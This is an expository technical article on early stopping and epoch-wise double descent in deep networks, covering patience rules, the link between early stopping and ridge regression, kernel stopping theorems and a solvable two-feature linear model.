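# Early stopping in deep networks and epoch-wise double descent

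## Training time, overfitting and the shapes of the test-error curve

Early stopping means ending training before a model has fitted its training data as closely as it can, or returning to a version saved earlier. It is a common guard against overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones, and it takes little extra compute. The usual reasoning is that error on new data falls to a minimum and then rises, so the best place to stop is at the minimum.

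In some neural networks, however, test error falls, rises, and then falls again if training continues long enough, occasionally to below its first minimum. Researchers call this epoch-wise double descent. An early-stopping rule that ends training during the rise misses the second fall.

### An image classifier with some wrong labels

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and belonging to one of ten classes, such as frogs, ships or trucks. Researchers normally train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. They can add label noise by giving a randomly chosen fraction of the training images wrong labels. If that fraction is a fifth, about 10,000 images are mislabelled, including some frogs labelled as trucks. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, draw the wrong labels once, before training starts, so a mislabelled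 frog keeps the label "truck" throughout and a network can memorize it.

A classifier is a function $h$ that assigns a class to every possible image. Its training error is the share of training images on which its answer differs from the label supplied, whether or not that label is right. (A classifier that recognized every object correctly would therefore have a training error of 20% here.) What matters in the end is the risk, the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. If each mistake costs 1 and each correct answer 0, the risk is simply the probability of a mistake. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call the two quantities the empirical error and the true risk. Written out, they are

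$$E_{\text{train}}(h) = \frac{\#\{i : h(x_i)\neq y_i\}}{n}, \qquad R(h) = \Pr\big(h(x)\neq y\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of the $n$ training images, $y_i$ is its label, and $(x,y)$ is a new image with its label. Nobody knows the distribution that new examples come from, so nobody can compute the risk. The test error, measured on the 10,000 held-out images, estimates it.

A neural network computes its answer from a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights $\theta$. Training lowers a loss $\hat L(\theta)$, a smooth stand-in for the training error, by gradient descent:

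$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} - \eta\,\nabla \hat L(\theta^{t}).$$

The gradient $\nabla\hat L$ points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so each update moves the weights the opposite way. The factor $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. In practice each update uses a small random batch of images (stochastic gradient descent), and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With batches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 updates. The step size can differ between weights, and *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) uses different step sizes for different parts of a model.

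A model is under-parameterized if it has too few weights to fit its training set and over-parameterized if it has more than enough. The interpolation threshold lies between the two, at the point where the model can just fit the training set with almost no error. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, expect it where the number of weights roughly equals the number of examples times the number of classes, or about 500,000 for CIFAR-10. That count is only a rough guide, since a large network also needs enough training time to reach a perfect fit.

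Many ordinary networks have more than enough capacity to memorize their training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network again reached 100% on the training images, but 85.75% on the test images. Its capacity to memorize random labels therefore did not prevent it from learning patterns that generalized when the labels were correct.

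### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The classical account of overfitting starts from a thought experiment. Imagine collecting many training sets $D$ of the same size and training a fresh model $\hat f_D$ on each. Write $\bar f(x)$ for the average prediction of these models on input $x$, $f^*(x)$ for the true value, and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise in the labels. For squared loss, the expected risk then splits into

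$$\mathbb{E}_D[R(\hat f_D)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[(f^*(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D,x}\big[(\hat f_D(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \sigma^2 .$$

Bias here means the squared bias, which is the squared error of the average prediction. Variance is the spread of the predictions around that average. The excess risk is the sum of bias and variance, and the remaining term is noise, which no predictor can remove.

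A tiny network that can only tell blue backgrounds from green ones has high bias, because it makes mostly the same mistakes whichever photographs it is trained on. A network that fits 10,000 wrong labels has high variance, because its predictions would change if different images were mislabeled. The bias-variance formula is exact for squared loss but only an analogy for counts of misclassified images.

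In classical theory, a richer class of models has lower bias and higher variance. The risk, which combines the two, therefore follows a U-shaped curve as the class grows richer, with underfitting on the left and overfitting on the right. Belkin and colleagues describe the textbook corollary that a model with zero training error will typically predict poorly.

The same reasoning applies to training time. Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, a practitioners' guide from the 1990s, divides training into phases. At first the network has learned hardly anything and bias dominates. Then comes a phase in which neither bias nor variance dominates. Later the weights grow larger and more varied, and variance dominates. Early stopping is meant to detect when this last phase begins.

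The bias-variance decomposition is an identity that holds for any test-error curve, so it doesn't require variance to keep growing. The U-shaped curve reflects an expectation about how bias and variance usually behave. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats double descent as compatible with the decomposition.

### Explicit and implicit regularization

Regularization refers to measures that reduce overfitting. Explicit regularization is a measure the designer adds on purpose, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training; or data augmentation, which adds cropped or mirrored copies of the images. Implicit regularization is a preference for simpler solutions that comes from how a model is trained, with no penalty added to the loss. Zhang and colleagues count early stopping as implicit because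 it changes only the length of training.

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) gave an early hint that training tends toward particular solutions. It reports experiments on small image datasets, without weight decay or dropout, in which test error kept falling as the networks grew beyond the size needed for zero training error, even with 5% of the labels randomized. For linear models, this tendency can be proved. If there are more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights may fit the data exactly. When stochastic gradient descent starts from zero and reaches an exact fit, it ends at the setting with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector).

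It is unclear whether a small norm explains good predictions. When Zhang and colleagues changed how they preprocessed a set of handwritten digits, the norm of their minimum-norm solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class of models to reliable prediction, but they know of no theorem that does so for the simplicity of an individual model. It is therefore safer to read "simpler" as shorthand for some measurable property, such as a small norm, than as an explanation.

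The benefit of stopping early also varies considerably. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an unregularized network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, reached 63.16% test accuracy during training but finished at 59.80%. The higher figure is an upper limit on what early stopping could have achieved in that run, because they picked the best moment by looking at the test results, which a practitioner cannot do. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, they saw no potential gain.

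### Early stopping as an algorithm

A practitioner needs a third set of examples to decide when to stop. The usual procedure goes as follows:

1. Set aside part of the training data as a validation set, and train only on the rest.
2. Measure the validation error at regular intervals, for example after every epoch.
3. Whenever the error reaches a new low, save a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) and set a counter to zero. Otherwise add one to the counter.
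4. Stop when the counter reaches a fixed number $T$, the patience, and return the saved checkpoint.

If $E_{\text{opt}}(t)$ is the lowest validation error up to check $t$, training stops at the first $t > T$ for which $E_{\text{opt}}(t) = E_{\text{opt}}(t-T)$, meaning that the last $T$ checks have not improved on the lowest error. If this never happens, training stops at a preset maximum number of epochs. The test set is used only at the end.

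The patience rule chooses a checkpoint and also, by ending training, determines which checkpoints will exist. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Don't stop me now*. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs, then compared the checkpoint that a patience of 20 would have returned with the best validation checkpoint from the full run. For networks with the common cross-entropy loss, and with validation accuracy as the criterion, the 95th percentile of the shortfall from the run's best test accuracy was 10.4% with full training and 19.8% with the patience rule. For a larger network on two image collections, the figures were 1.8% and 3.0%. Stopping early clearly reduces test accuracy in the bad cases, but the figures combine runs that would have gone through a second descent with runs that had only paused on a plateau or a bump.

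*Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) compared 14 stopping criteria on 12 prediction problems, using 12 network layouts, three random splits of each dataset and three runs per combination, for a total of 1,296 runs. Each run supplied a result for every criterion. Some criteria stopped training when the validation error exceeded its lowest value so far by a set percentage. Others also depended on how fast the training error was still falling. A third family stopped training after the validation error had risen over several successive five-epoch strips. This family resembles patience, but a single small dip in the error restarts its count, whereas patience keeps counting until the error reaches a new low.

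Slower stopping criteria gave about 4% lower test error on average but required about four times as much training. Even the fastest criterion matched the best validation result of any criterion in 59% of runs, and the most successful did so in 80%. Prechelt advised using a fast criterion unless such a small improvement justified the extra computing time.

That advice reflects the small experiments of its period. The largest single-layer networks had 32 hidden units, no dataset had more than 7,200 examples, and training never ran past 3,000 epochs. Even so, the validation curves were irregular. One had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began around epoch 400, and the best, at epoch 205, was only 1.1% better than a minimum at epoch 45. Prechelt also cites a 1991 proof by Baldi and Chauvin that linear networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs can have up to $n$ such minima during training.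 It is therefore impossible to tell from the start of a curve whether its lowest point has passed. However, Prechelt did not see a large difference between the first minimum and the later ones.

### Three curves, and two kinds of double descent

Plotted against epochs, and with small wiggles ignored, test error in the studies that follow takes one of three shapes:

| Shape | Example on CIFAR-10 | What a patience rule does |
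|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | A network too small to fit the noisy training set | Lets training run until progress ends |
| U | A medium-sized network that can only just fit it | Stops soon after the bottom and returns it |
| Fall, rise, fall | A large network that fits it with room to spare | Usually stops during the rise and returns the first low |

Nakkiran and colleagues, who named epoch-wise double descent, recorded all three shapes with 20% of the labels wrong. The shape depends on label noise as well as model size. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that ResNet18, a standard image network, improved steadily on clean CIFAR-10 labels, but with label noise its validation accuracy peaked, fell and then recovered.

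Suppose that, on a curve of the third shape, the error reaches its first low at epoch 30 and does not get below that level again until epoch 800. A patience of 20 epochs would end training at epoch 50, and only a patience of at least 770 would reach the better model. But if the second descent never gets below the first low, the extra training is wasted. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) calls stopping "beneficial" only if the estimated risk at the stopping point is lower than the estimated risk after unlimited training.

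Epoch-wise double descent appears in the test error of a single model as it trains, whereas model-wise double descent appears in the final test error of models of increasing size, each trained for as long as possible. On a chart with model size on the horizontal axis and epochs on the vertical axis, epoch-wise double descent follows a vertical line and model-wise double descent follows a horizontal one. Because the two error curves have similar shapes, some writers treat them as one phenomenon. The survey *Regularisation in neural networks* (2026) describes both as occurring past the interpolation threshold. Heckel and Yilmaz disagree, and report that even under-parameterized models can show epoch-wise double descent.

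Model-wise double descent was discovered long before the epoch-wise kind. Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, shows it without a neural network by fitting polynomials of increasing degree to 51 evenly spaced samples of a smooth curve. The error falls, then climbs steeply as the polynomials start to swing wildly between the samples, and falls again at degrees above 50, where there are more coefficients than points. The first half of that plot dates back to 1901. In machine learning, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace the effect to experiments by Vallet and colleagues in 1989, who varied the number of examples instead of the size of the model, and to a theoretical analysis by Opper and colleagues in 1990. Duin showed it on real data in 2000, plotting error against the number of input features. Belkin and colleagues later named it "double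 descent" and found it in two-layer neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees). The effect is not universal. Some of the early studies that Loog and colleagues collected include a linear classifier, the support vector machine, whose error showed no such peak.

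## Proofs that stopping early acts like a penalty on the weights

The effect of early stopping can be calculated exactly for a linear model with squared loss. It shrinks the weights toward zero in much the same way as ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Both shrink the weights most in directions where the training examples hardly differ.

### The calculation for least squares

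Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of the $n$ training examples and one column for each feature. Let $y$ hold the labels, and let the model predict $X\beta$ with weights $\beta$. The loss is $\frac{1}{2n}\|y-X\beta\|^2$. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its time $t$ corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so 100 steps of size 0.1 reach $t=10$. Starting from zero, the weights follow

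$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac1n X^\top(y-X\beta),\qquad \beta(0)=0.$$

The matrix $X^\top X/n$ has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1,v_2,\dots$, and if the features average zero, the eigenvalue $s_i$ is the variance of the data along $v_i$. Write $c_i=v_i^\top\beta$ for the weight in that direction and $\hat c_i$ for the value that fits the training data best. Multiplying the equation by $v_i^\top$ splits it into a separate equation for each direction:

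$$\frac{dc_i}{dt}=s_i(\hat c_i-c_i)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c_i(t)=\big(1-e^{-ts_i}\big)\,\hat c_i .$$

The fraction $1-e^{-ts_i}$ is the filter factor, the share of the full least-squares solution that the model has learned in direction $i$. It grows quickly in directions with large variance and stays at zero in directions with none, so training from zero ends at the smallest-norm solution when many solutions fit the data.

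Ridge regression minimizes $\frac1n\|y-X\beta\|^2+\lambda\|\beta\|^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative in direction $i$ to zero gives $s_i(c_i-\hat c_i)+\lambda c_i=0$, so ridge has the filter factor $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared the two methods at $\lambda=1/t$. For $t=10$, and therefore $\lambda=0.1$, the values are:

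| Variance $s$ | Gradient flow, $1-e^{-ts}$ | Ridge, $s/(s+\lambda)$ | Penalty that would match gradient flow exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.5 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

Gradient flow and ridge both recover most of the least-squares weight in the strongest direction and less than a tenth of it in the weakest. They differ most at $s=0.1$, where gradient flow reaches 63% of the least-squares weight and ridge reaches half. At $s=1$, gradient flow has almost reached the least-squares weight, while ridge is 9% below it. No single $\lambda$ makes the two agree in every direction.

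Early stopping and a weight penalty agree exactly if the penalty may differ between directions. Solving $s/(s+q)=1-e^{-ts}$ for the penalty $q$ gives $q=s/(e^{ts}-1)$, the last column of the table. This penalty is close to $1/t$ in very weak directions and nearly vanishes in strong ones. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, proved a similar equivalence for ordinary gradient descent with any schedule of step sizes. So for least squares, early stopping is equivalent to a penalty on the weights that depends on the training inputs and the stopping time.

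Ridge regression also approaches gradient flow when it is repeated, with each round fitting what the previous rounds left over. After $k$ rounds with $\lambda=k/t$, the unlearned share is $(1+ts/k)^{-k}$. As *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026) notes, this tends to $e^{-ts}$ as $k$ grows. For $ts=1$, one round leaves 50% unlearned, two rounds leave 44%, and the limit is 37%.

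### Why it helps to learn weak directions last

Suppose the labels come from true weights with value $c_i^*$ in direction $i$, plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The least-squares value $\hat c_i$ equals $c_i^*$ plus an error of variance $\sigma^2/(ns_i)$. When examples barely differ along direction $i$, small errors in their labels cause large errors in $\hat c_i$. The variance of the error in $\hat c_i$ is 100 times larger when $s_i=0.01$ than when $s_i=1$.

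If the true weights are roughly the same size in all directions, then what least squares fits in the weak directions is mostly noise. This assumption can fail. A weak direction may have a large true weight, which is real signal, but gradient flow still learns it late.

The expected squared error of the weight in direction $i$ is

$$E_i(t)=\underbrace{(c_i^*)^2e^{-2ts_i}}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{ns_i}\big(1-e^{-ts_i}\big)^2}_{\text{variance}} .$$

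Bias falls and variance rises. When signal and noise are both present, differentiating shows that the sum has exactly one minimum, at

$$t_i=\frac{1}{s_i}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{n s_i (c_i^*)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With 100 examples, $\sigma^2=1$ and a true weight of 1 in each direction, the best stopping times are about 4.6 for $s=1$, 24 for $s=0.1$ and 69 for $s=0.01$, so a single stopping time for the whole model has to be a compromise.

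### How close the risks of the two methods are

Similar filter factors don't by themselves guarantee similar errors, but Ali and colleagues proved a bound with a short argument. Write $x=ts$ and set $\lambda=1/t$. Gradient flow leaves the share $e^{-x}$ unlearned and ridge leaves $1/(1+x)$. The first is never larger, so gradient flow never has more bias. Its filter factor is at most 1.2985 times that of ridge, and since variance grows with the square of the filter factor, its variance is at most 1.6862 times as large. Adding up the directions gives

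$$\text{Risk}\big(\text{gradient flow at }t\big)\le 1.6862\cdot\text{Risk}\big(\text{ridge at }\lambda=1/t\big).$$

This number is often rounded to 1.69. Risk here means the expected squared distance between the learned and the true weights. The bound holds at every time, for any true weights and any table of features, as long as the noise has mean zero, constant variance and no correlation between examples. It also holds for the error in predicting the noise-free values at the training inputs.

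For new inputs, which matter more in practice, the proof works only on average over true weights with no preferred direction. Ali and colleagues did not know whether the result holds for every fixed set of true weights. With the same averaging and both methods tuned optimally, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.2147. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the largest ratio along the whole path was 1.2164, and the ratio between the two methods' lowest risks was 1.0036.

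Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, compared the risk of gradient descent and ridge on new inputs without averaging over the true weights. They assumed that the labels follow a linear model with noise of bounded variance, and that the features, once rescaled to remove their correlations, are independent and rarely take extreme values. The excess risk of gradient descent is then at most a constant times that of ridge, when the stopping time is inversely proportional to $\lambda$. But on some problems the excess risk of ridge, even with the best $\lambda$, exceeds that of gradient descent by a factor that grows as a power of $n$. The filter factors suggest why, since in a strong direction the bias of gradient flow shrinks exponentially with $ts$, while that of ridge shrinks only like $1/(ts)^2$.

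*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) shows that, in its high-dimensional linear setting, the best explicit penalty is nearly as accurate as any method can be, but the best early stopping is not. This is compatible with the "within a constant factor" guarantee of Wu and colleagues, because the constant can be above 1. Under their assumptions, early stopping can be somewhat worse than ridge, but not drastically worse.

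The penalty that early stopping resembles also depends on the training algorithm. *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression* (2025) cites work that links coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, to a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) gives a general way to establish such links that covers mirror descent, a family of methods that replace ordinary distance between weights with other measures of distance.

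### The ball argument

A second explanation of early stopping is based on how far the weights move overall, rather than along separate directions. A short training run can't move them far from where they started, so it can only reach a limited set of functions.

The distance follows from a simple calculation. Under gradient flow the weights $\theta$ move at a speed equal to the length of the gradient, and the loss falls at a rate equal to the square of that length. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, for any differentiable loss $L$ that cannot go below zero,

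$$\|\theta(t)-\theta(0)\|\le\sqrt{t\,\big(L(\theta(0))-L(\theta(t))\big)}\le\sqrt{t\,L(\theta(0))}.$$

If the initial loss is 1, the weights lie within 3.2 of their starting point at $t=10$ and within 32 at $t=1{,}000$. *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) proved a version of this bound for ordinary gradient descent with squared loss. If all labels lie between $-M$ and $M$, the norm of the solution is at most $M$ times the square root of the sum of the step sizes.

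In a linear model, limiting the weights to a small ball also limits the model to a small set of functions. If the weight vector has length $r$, the predictions for two inputs at distance $d$ differ by at most $rd$, so the model can't fit very different noisy labels on two similar examples until $r$ is large. The bound on how far the weights move also applies to neural networks, but in a network a small change in the weights can change the predictions a great deal. The argument carries over most directly to networks that stay close to a linear approximation during training.

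Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that training time controls a network's effective complexity, the number of examples its training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Heckel and Yilmaz present the ball argument as the intuition behind this conjecture and say the argument's formal versions belong to the under-parameterized regime. That seems too narrow, since the norm bound of Yao and colleagues also holds in infinite-dimensional function spaces, where training can eventually fit every example.

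A more serious limitation is that the argument only gives an upper bound on how far the weights move. The ball keeps growing with $\sqrt t$ even after the weights have nearly stopped moving, and a larger ball doesn't imply that the model inside it predicts worse.

The link to a penalty becomes exact if the penalty measures the length of the path the weights have travelled instead of their distance from the start. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) proves that adding a penalty on the squared path length leaves the path of gradient flow unchanged and only makes training stop earlier along it. The proof assumes that the loss is strictly convex in the model's outputs. The resulting stopping rule needs no validation set, but someone still has to choose the strength of the penalty.

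### Theorems about when to stop

Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, studied a procedure that fits a simple smooth curve to the data, fits another to the residuals, adds the two, and repeats. If the smoother used for each fit has eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ in direction $k$, then after the first fit and $m$ repetitions the filter factor is $1-(1-\lambda_k)^{m+1}$. The filter factor for gradient descent with a fixed step size has the same form.

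Their theorems assume fixed inputs, independent noise of constant variance, and a symmetric linear smoother with eigenvalues above 0 and at most 1. Bias shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while variance grows by less each round. In the limit the procedure fits every noisy label, and its mean squared error equals the noise variance $\sigma^2$. Unless the smoother already reproduces the data exactly, stopping after some finite number of rounds gives a strictly lower error.

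For smoothing splines, Bühlmann and Yu proved that a suitable number of rounds achieves the minimax rate, the fastest rate at which any method can reduce the worst-case error over a class of functions as the sample size $n$ grows. If the true function has $\nu$ derivatives, the squared error shrinks like $n^{-2\nu/(2\nu+1)}$. With cubic splines, this takes on the order of $n^{4/5}$ rounds for $\nu=2$ and $n^{4/7}$ for $\nu=3$. Since $\nu$ is unknown in practice, the theorem doesn't give a usable stopping time, and they recommended choosing one with a test set or cross-validation.

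Their simulations also showed how slowly overfitting can set in. In one example, the error would approach 2 in the limit, but after 761 rounds it had reached only 1.088.

Yao and colleagues allowed random inputs and a much wider range of models, called kernel methods. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and the model's prediction is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. Their proof compares gradient descent on the training data with a hypothetical gradient descent on the true risk, both starting at zero. The hypothetical path leads to the best possible predictor, but the real path gradually drifts away from the hypothetical one.

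With a constant step size, the gap between the paths after $t$ steps is at most of order $t/\sqrt n$. The imaginary path's remaining distance to its target is at most of order $t^{-r}$, where $r$ describes how smooth the target is relative to the kernel. Balancing the two terms gives

$$t^*\approx n^{1/(2r+2)},\qquad \text{error}\lesssim n^{-r/(2r+2)} .$$

For $r=1$ and 10,000 examples, $t^*$ is 10 steps, and halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data. The theorem assumes bounded labels, a bounded kernel and a known $r$.

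Yao and colleagues called their rates suboptimal, since the best rate that doesn't depend on the kernel is $n^{-r/(2r+1)}$. They also pointed out that early stopping has an advantage over ridge because it avoids saturation, where ridge's bias stops improving once $r$ exceeds 1. However, the rate they proved beats the $n^{-1/3}$ then known for ridge only when $r$ is above 2. Wu and colleagues' survey of later results confirms the advantage for a standard family of linear problems, where gradient descent achieves the minimax rate at every level of smoothness and ridge does so only up to $r=1$.

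Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, replaced the unknown smoothness with quantities that one can compute from the training data. Let $\eta_t$ be the sum of the step sizes so far, and let $\hat\lambda_1,\dots,\hat\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between training examples, divided by $n$. Squared and rearranged, their rule stops just before

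$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\min\{1,\eta_t\hat\lambda_i\}>\frac{1}{4e^2\eta_t}.$$

Each term in the sum is between one and two times the filter factor in its direction, so the left side estimates the variance. The right side is proportional to an upper bound on the squared bias. Training stops once the left side exceeds the right.

The true function must belong to the space that the kernel generates, and the noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The step sizes must never increase or exceed a fixed limit, and their running sum $\eta_t$ must grow without bound. Then, with high probability, the squared error at the training inputs is at most $4/(e\eta_t)$ at every step up to the stopping time. After that time, the expected error has a lower bound that rises with $\eta_t$. For several classes of kernels, the error at the stopping time shrinks at the minimax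 rate at both the training inputs and new ones.

In simulations with a V-shaped function and up to 300 examples, the rule performed better than a method that held out half the data when there were more than 50 examples. The comparison favoured the rule somewhat, because the kernel suited the function. Raskutti and colleagues acknowledged that holding out data might work better with a badly chosen kernel. Their rule also needs the noise level $\sigma$, which they estimated from the data.

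Other stopping rules use the size of the residuals. The discrepancy principle stops training when the training error is about as large as the noise, since further improvement would probably come from fitting noise. *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* (2026) applies it to stochastic gradient descent, and *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (2026) extends a smoothed version to networks that behave like kernel methods.

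### Classification

Early stopping can matter even more for classification than for regression. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, has no finite best solution when it can separate the training classes perfectly, because scaling up weights that separate them always lowers the training loss. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the labels follow a logistic model and proves that the excess logistic risk vanishes with early stopping but diverges to infinity if training continues forever. To reach a small excess error rate, early stopping needs polynomially many examples, while any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many.

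*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) proves that stopped gradient descent is also optimal for separating two Gaussian clouds of points. But the proof uses an oracle stopping time, which depends on facts about the distribution that a practitioner wouldn't know.

For some kernel methods, stopping early doesn't help, even when many labels are random. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, calculated the exact error of kernel gradient flow in a model where most labels follow a linear rule and the rest are coin flips. The calculation applies when the numbers of examples and input dimensions grow in proportion.

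In that limit the kernel splits into a linear part, which can learn the rule, and a remainder, which lets the model memorize the random labels. Let $b$ be the strength of the remainder relative to the linear part. At the end of training, the filter factor for the linear rule is $s/(s+b)$, the same as for ridge regression with $\lambda=b$, so the kernel itself acts as a penalty. If $b$ is too small, the error reaches its minimum at a finite time and then rises. If $b$ is large enough, the error keeps falling until the model fits every label, including the random ones. At the boundary between the two cases, the fully trained model has a lower error than any other kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time.

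### More than one minimum

The classical theorems give upper and lower bounds on the error, but don't determine the shape of the error curve between them. After Raskutti and colleagues' stopping time, the lower bound rises steadily, but the error could still fall as long as it stays above that bound.

The formula for a single direction is more precise, and it gives an error curve with one minimum. In the earlier example, with best stopping times of 4.6, 24 and 69, the total error also has a single minimum, close to 69, because the large improvement in the weakest direction outweighs the small losses in the other two. But the proofs do not guarantee this, and a sum of several U-shaped curves can have more than one minimum. Heckel and Yilmaz accordingly note that the earlier theory of early stopping does not predict double descent.

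Many stopping rules nevertheless rely on a single minimum. *Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models* (2024) describes the risk as U-shaped in the settings it considers, and assumes that a practitioner wants to stop as soon as it rises. The rule in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* tries to stop at the first local minimum. Even the oracle that Raskutti and colleagues used as a benchmark, with access to the true error at every step, stops when that error first increases.

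## Exact calculations in which the error falls, rises and falls again

The three U-shaped curves in the previous section's example, one for each direction of the data, added up to a curve with one minimum. With other amounts of signal and noise, the sum can have two minima. Heckel and Yilmaz built such a case from ordinary linear regression. Other solvable models produce the same shape under different assumptions, in one case without any label noise.

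### One error curve per feature

Each example has $d$ independent features. Feature $i$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The label is $y=\sum_i x_i\theta_i+z$, where $\theta_i$ is the true weight of feature $i$ and $z$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The model starts with all its weights $\hat\theta_i$ at zero and trains by gradient descent on squared loss, with a separate step size $\eta_i$ for each feature. Its risk is

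$$R=\sigma^2+\sum_{i=1}^d\sigma_i^2(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2 .$$

The earlier example measured errors in the weights themselves. Here the variance $\sigma_i^2$ multiplies each squared error, because a wrong weight has little effect on predictions if its feature hardly varies.

Let $e_i(t)=\hat\theta_i-\theta_i$ be the error in weight $i$ after $t$ steps. In general, a gradient step on one weight also depends on the errors in all the others, because features that are independent in the population are slightly correlated in any finite training set. If the number of examples $n$ is far larger than $d$, these correlations almost vanish and each weight evolves separately:

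$$e_i(t+1)=(1-\eta_i\sigma_i^2)\,e_i(t)+\eta_i g_i .$$

The number $g_i$ is the average product of feature $i$ and the noise over the training set. It measures how well the feature happens to match the noise. Over many training sets it averages zero and has variance $\sigma_i^2\sigma^2/n$. Since the weights start at zero, $e_i(0)=-\theta_i$, and summing the geometric series gives

$$e_i(t)=-(1-\eta_i\sigma_i^2)^t\,\theta_i+\frac{g_i}{\sigma_i^2}\Big(1-(1-\eta_i\sigma_i^2)^t\Big).$$

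Squaring this, averaging over the noise and multiplying by $\sigma_i^2$ gives the contribution of feature $i$ to the excess risk:

$$U_i(t)=\underbrace{\sigma_i^2\theta_i^2(1-\eta_i\sigma_i^2)^{2t}}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1-(1-\eta_i\sigma_i^2)^t\Big)^2}_{\text{variance}} .$$

As before, the bias shrinks with every step while the variance grows, here towards $\sigma^2/n$. The expression in the large brackets is the filter factor for discrete steps instead of continuous time. The product $\eta_i\sigma_i^2$ determines how fast it changes.

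Heckel and Yilmaz prove in Theorem 1 that, with high probability over the training set, the true risk stays close to $\sigma^2+\sum_iU_i(t)$. The theorem requires that no step size exceed $1/\sigma_i^2$ and that there be far more examples than features.

The theorem is weakest when learning speeds differ widely, which is also when double descent is most likely. In the proof, the error bound's $d/n$ term is multiplied by the square of the ratio between the fastest and slowest speeds. The proof also requires $n/d$ to be at least 300 times that squared ratio, so speeds that differ by a factor of 100 require at least three million examples per feature. Another term in the bound, proportional to $\sigma^2\sqrt d/n$, is small compared with the total variance only if there are many features. With few features, the formula describes the average over many training sets, and a single run can look quite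 different.

### A fast feature and a slow one

Heckel and Yilmaz illustrate the formula with two features. The fast one has standard deviation $\sigma_1=1$ and true weight 1.5, and the slow one has standard deviation $\sigma_2=0.15$ and true weight 10. Both features have a step size of 0.05 and a signal $\sigma_i^2\theta_i^2$ of 2.25, so they matter equally for prediction, but the model learns the fast one about 44 times faster.

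Setting $\sigma^2/n$ to 2.25 as well keeps the arithmetic simple, since each $U_i$ then starts at 2.25, falls to half of that and climbs back. (This is a lot of noise. With 100 examples, the noise variance would be 225, against a total signal of 4.5.) The excess risk, rounded to two decimals, develops as follows:

| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
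| 14 | 1.13 | 2.18 | 3.31 |
| 80 | 2.18 | 1.90 | 4.07 |
| 616 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 3.38 |
| Limit | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |

By step 14 the model has learned half of the fast feature's weight, which is the best compromise between signal and noise, and almost none of the slow feature's. By step 80 it has fitted nearly all the noise it can fit through the fast feature. After that, only the slow feature's weight still changes. The excess risk falls until step 616, when that weight reaches its own best value, and rises from then on.

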